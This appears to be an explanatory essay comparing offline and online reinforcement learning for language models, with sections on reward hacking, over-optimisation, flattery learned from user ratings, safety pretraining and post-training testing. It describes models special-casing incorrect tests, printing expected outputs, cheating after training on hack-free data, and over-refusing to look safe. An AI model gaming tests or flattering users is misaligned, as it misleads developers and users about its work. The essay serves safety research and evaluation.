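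Offline training can save more compute when each new attempt requires a simulator. *OGPO* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, reports a training time of about 68 hours on four GPUs for four sets of tasks, while online GRPO took about 175 hours on eight GPUs for one set. Per set of tasks, that is 68 GPU-hours against 1,400. The factor of 20 is only a rough guide because the two methods ran on different types of GPU, and it compares only GPU time, not performance.

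Online training is also coming to need less computation, so such ratios quickly go out of date. In *Learning-Zone Energy*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) select prompts on which the current model succeeds about half the time, favoring those that were hard at the start. Training on 40% of the prompts at each step matched or beat training on all of them, and they estimate that it cut computation by 36%. Most of the reduction is in the model updates, because the method still generates answers to nearly every prompt before selecting. It skips only prompts that the model has solved completely in two successive epochs, and retests some of them later.

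Developers can avoid much of the choice between offline and online training by collecting new data occasionally. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, refreshing the generating model every 100 steps was enough, and between refreshes many machines can generate and score responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. But on chat, the same interval made training unstable, so they used intervals of five and ten steps. With only 1,000 chat prompts, one pass over the data took 32 steps, so an interval of 100 meant about three passes over the prompts using the same old model to generate responses. A developer with a fixed dataset and some budget for new samples could therefore train offline first, then compare one more offline epoch with one round of fresh data, each with the same budget.

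## Whether fixed data limits reward hacking and other misbehaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the score's designers didn't intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that prints the expected outputs of the visible tests instead of solving the problem. According to the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, models that hack rewards during training can also become misaligned more generally and pursue aims their developers didn't choose. Offline training removes the usual way of learning hacks, which is trial and error against a live scorer. How much that helps depends on what the data contains and how strongly the loss favours high scores.

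### The case for offline training

An offline agent takes no actions until training ends, so it can't delete files or insult customers while it learns, as an online agent might by trying things out. Recorded human behaviour also follows many rules that nobody wrote into the score. If support staff never read a customer's private messages to diagnose a fault, a model that imitates their best conversations probably won't either, even if the score has no penalty for it.

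Offline training also limits how far a scoring error can spread. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses is a hack that wrongly gets top marks, and training keeps the best-scoring tenth. After one round, 1% of the model's responses are hacks. Offline training stops there, but if that model writes the next dataset, the share rises to 10% after the second round and 100% after the third. Taking half of the training data in every round from the original collection would slow the growth, but the share would still reach 28% after three rounds.

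A fixed dataset also leaves time for careful scoring. An expert who spends ten minutes on each response could score 10,000 of them in about one working year, but a million responses from an online run would take the same expert about a century. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes cases where the true reward is too expensive to use in training, so developers replace it with a trained reward model, and the agent may exploit situations where that model is wrong.

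Finally, people can read the data before the model learns from it. In the example above, a random sample of 300 records from the whole dataset would have a 26% chance of including at least one hack, compared with 95% for a sample of the same size from the kept tenth. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on the examples with the most weight.

In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley (2025) considers online reinforcement learning the most dangerous approach because the model can search for scoring errors anywhere. He considers offline reinforcement learning less dangerous because the model can learn only from errors in the scores of recorded text. He prefers conditional training during pretraining, which Korbak and colleagues tested. He argues that a policy trained to maximise a score will produce text unlike its training data once people start using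 the model, while a model trained to imitate has no built-in tendency to do so.

The last distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because conditional training with a threshold label has the same ideal policy as filtering, itself a form of offline reinforcement learning. The losses differ in how much they can raise the probability of a single response. A filter that keeps 30% of the data makes a response at most about 3.3 times as likely, whereas exponential weights at β = 0.1 made the wrongly scored answer E almost 10,000 times as likely. Labelled pretraining with an easily met threshold is therefore safer than aggressive offline optimisation, but a very strict threshold could remove much of that advantage.

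### Over-optimisation without new samples

A scoring error that is already in the data can do harm without any trial and error. Suppose D in the running example is a flattering answer with a true quality of 0.2, although the scorer gives it 0.9. The other three scores are correct. As β falls, the ideal policy π* changes as follows:

| β | KL from π_ref (nats) | Measured score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
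| No training | 0 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

True quality rises at first because A becomes less likely and C more likely, then falls once D starts to displace C. At β = 0.1, the measured score has more than doubled, but the answers are slightly worse than before training.

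Filtering with a threshold of 0.5 gives a true quality of 0.53, because it gives D no more weight than C. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only D, and quality drops to 0.20. If D were missing from the data, weighted likelihood at β = 0.1 would reach 0.68. Poor coverage therefore improves the result here, although it was a handicap when D was the best answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised against the proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of several samples, and tracked the gold score. The gold score followed a differently shaped curve for each method, and the coefficients of both curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

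DPO and similar losses also over-optimise, even without new samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares DPO with two other pairwise losses, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Over-optimisation followed consistent trends across limits on KL divergence. Limited computing power kept the study from testing larger models, so it doesn't show whether the effect shrinks with scale.

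These results show that a model can exploit a score it never queries. Unlike pairwise losses, weighted likelihood doesn't let probability drift to unscored responses, but it can still favour a bad recorded response, as the table shows.

Reward hacking can also occur after training, when a developer generates several responses and shows the user the one that a reward model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with proxy reward models trained on another model's preferences. In some settings the true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, and in others it fell from the start. The problem was worse with noisy labels and more apparent when the proxy had less training data. Choosing at random, with a preference for higher-scoring responses, reduced the damage when the strength of that preference was well tuned. A team that scored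 its dataset carefully by hand can therefore lose the benefit by using a cheap reward model to choose responses later.

### What imitation can still teach

Dearnaley expects a capable model trained on 99% good text to behave well about 99% of the time, at least on prompts like those in the data. Critics replied that a small amount of planted text can influence a model far more than its share of the data suggests. They added that asking a model to act as an agent is already very unlike ordinary training text. Even a 1% failure rate is serious for agents, because if each step is good 99% of the time and failures are independent, only 37% of 100-step tasks contain no bad step.

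Dearnaley suggests combining several imperfect systems, for example by majority vote. If three systems each failed 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority vote would fail 2.8% of the time. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and if their errors always coincided, voting would leave the failure rate at 10%.

Training can also teach the wrong goal even when it doesn't maximise anything. In the debate over Dearnaley's post, Herd argued that a supervised dataset of actions people like would contain much the same examples that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards. Either method could teach a model to agree with people and flatter them. Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) also raises the problem of agents whose memories change their behaviour after training.

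Training on fixed data can still teach a chatbot to flatter users if they rate flattery highly. Suppose half of a chatbot's recorded replies flatter the user and half correct a mistake. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the flattering replies and 40% of the corrections. If the trainer keeps only replies with a thumbs-up, two thirds of the remaining data is flattery. If the trainer instead keeps every reply and labels it good or bad by its rating, two thirds of the replies labelled good are flattery. Changing the loss can't fix these ratings, but rescoring the replies with a slower scorer that checks whether each one is true could.

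Fixed data is harder to use for tasks that need new ideas. Dearnaley's critics gave the example of an AI that founds a company on an original business plan. Nobody has tried the plan, so no dataset can contain an example of it succeeding. Dearnaley replied that developers could first build assistants for executives and collect data from their work, or train a system that generalises from easier tasks. Either might work, but a model that generalises so far from its data is also acting in situations that no checked labels cover.

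The disagreement is partly about whether such tasks require reinforcement learning at all. One critic suggested that a computer could master a chess variant with shorter moves for rooks and bishops only through reinforcement learning. Another replied that editing the rules of an older chess engine would probably be enough, and the first critic conceded the example. With present models, online training usually beat the offline methods tested against it, so a developer who stays offline for safety may end up with a less capable model.

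### Safety pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filters and labels on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 14 times as many as Korbak and colleagues' models. Two classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, and each text received the higher of the two scores. Another model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history involved. It turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into articles about ethics.

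The researchers also inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. At inference, a method called SafeBeam extends several candidate texts at once. At each step it discards the half most likely to continue with the marker.

All the models then went through instruction tuning that included refusals. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a harmless set of grade-school mathematics problems, to see whether the refusals would survive. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, in percent:

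| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After mathematics training | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Maini and colleagues' claim that safety pretraining makes a model robust to later fine-tuning. Mathematics training returned the standard model to 88% of its original compliance rate, the safety-pretrained model to 80%, and the version with SafeBeam to 72%. Most of the final difference therefore existed before instruction tuning. Much of it also depends on SafeBeam, which anyone with the model's weights can turn off. Still, even without a special search at inference, the compliance rate was 23.0% instead of 38.8%, which is a useful reduction.

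Training the model only on text with a harm score of 0 raised its compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text reduced compliance to 33.6%, adding the refusals as well reduced it to 25.1%, and adding the articles about ethics reduced it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The strict filter also left less varied text, which could explain part of the increase after filtering.

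This is compatible with Rathi and Radford, who used a filter to remove medical knowledge. They wanted to make the model unable to do something, whereas a model has to learn to refuse from examples. The timing of the labels also mattered. Compliance after mathematics training was about 8% when the marker was in the pretraining data and about 30% when it appeared only during instruction tuning.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. More documents about bad behaviour made the models noticeably more misaligned. More documents about good behaviour cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

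Dearnaley's 2026 follow-up, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, describes Anthropic's use of a similar method. After pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the company trains its model Claude on documents in which an AI acts well in morally difficult situations. Dearnaley says that misbehaviour typically fell about five-fold across published research, and reports that adding good examples mattered much more than removing bad ones. One reader objected that Anthropic had followed this stage only with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and that training for helpfulness or new abilities might weaken the effect more.

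### Hack-free data that taught hacking

Even if a filter removes every response whose final answer cheats, the remaining data can still teach a model to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by handling the incorrect one as a special case. The prompt encouraged the model to cheat in this way, and it did so 28% of the time.

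The researchers then sampled ten responses per problem, kept the ones that didn't cheat, and used a judge model to remove any remaining hacks. They also checked by hand and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the model's written reasoning. They fine-tuned the same model on these solutions but removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts.

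After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the same solutions but kept the original prompts, cheating fell. The difference therefore came from the mismatch between the prompt that produced the data and the prompt used in training.

The reasoning probably explains much of the effect. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the reasoning discussed adding a special case for the incorrect tests, but the model then wrote a correct program. Training on these examples without the original prompt teaches the model to consider cheating when nobody has suggested it, and the model sometimes cheats on new problems.

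The effect depends on the starting model. Among other models trained on the same data, cheating increased in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the encouragement still led to more cheating than keeping it. The experiment covers only one kind of task. It also didn't include training on the programs without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning is responsible. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why today's leading models hack rewards.

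For offline training, the result means that a score for the final answer isn't enough to judge an example. The dataset should also record the prompt under which a model wrote each response, and the filter should check the reasoning as well as the answer. Azarbal has since described a beneficial way to use different prompts for generation and training. The model generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those responses paired with prompts that are more tolerant of it.

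A filter aimed at one kind of bad behaviour may also miss data that causes other kinds. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What to test after training

The developer should start by running the same safety tests on the starting model and the trained one. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the same data raised the rate of cheating in one model and lowered it in another, so the developer can tell little about the effect of training from the trained model's results alone. Agents should be tested in a closed environment, because testing is the first time an offline-trained agent acts on its own.

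The training score can't distinguish a solution from a hack that earns the same points. In *SimHack* (2026), a coding model earns the same reward whether it passes the full set of tests or a weaker check that it can exploit. The researchers therefore label each program as a hack, a correct solution or neither. A correct solution must pass every held-out test and show no sign of hacking. A program that works can still count as a hack if it shows an intention to cheat.

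The developer can also change the loophole and see whether the answer changes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) does this with mathematics problems whose prompts contain a hint that gives away the answer. Replacing the hint with a wrong one is a stricter test than removing it, because a model that copies the hint will repeat the wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to copy the hint failed in both cases. For code, the developer can similarly change the visible tests and check the program against hidden ones.

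Someone should also read a random sample of responses, including failures. In *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 programs by a model trained with online reinforcement learning and found hacks in 60 of them (8.6%), mostly memorised sample outputs. Of those 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests and the other also contained a correct general solution, so the hacks added almost nothing to the benchmark score. Anyone who checked only that score, or only the programs that passed, would have missed how often the model produced hacks.

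Test prompts should include ones that tempt the model to cheat and ones written by an attacker who adapts to earlier answers, since Korbak and colleagues' models were still getting worse after ten rounds of such attacks. If the training data had labels, the model should be tested with the good label, the bad label and no label. The tests also need harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model can look safe by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues used 300 such requests and found no increase in refusals.

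Detecting rare failures takes larger samples. If a model passes all 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the results are weak evidence about prompts unlike those tested, so the developer should add new kinds of prompts as well as more of the same kind.

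The tests should cover the system people will use, including any reward model that chooses between responses. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should fine-tune a copy on something harmless, such as mathematics, and repeat the safety tests, because this kind of fine-tuning undid most of the standard model's refusals in the safety pretraining experiment. If the weights will be public, the developer should also run every test without SafeBeam or any other protection that users can remove.
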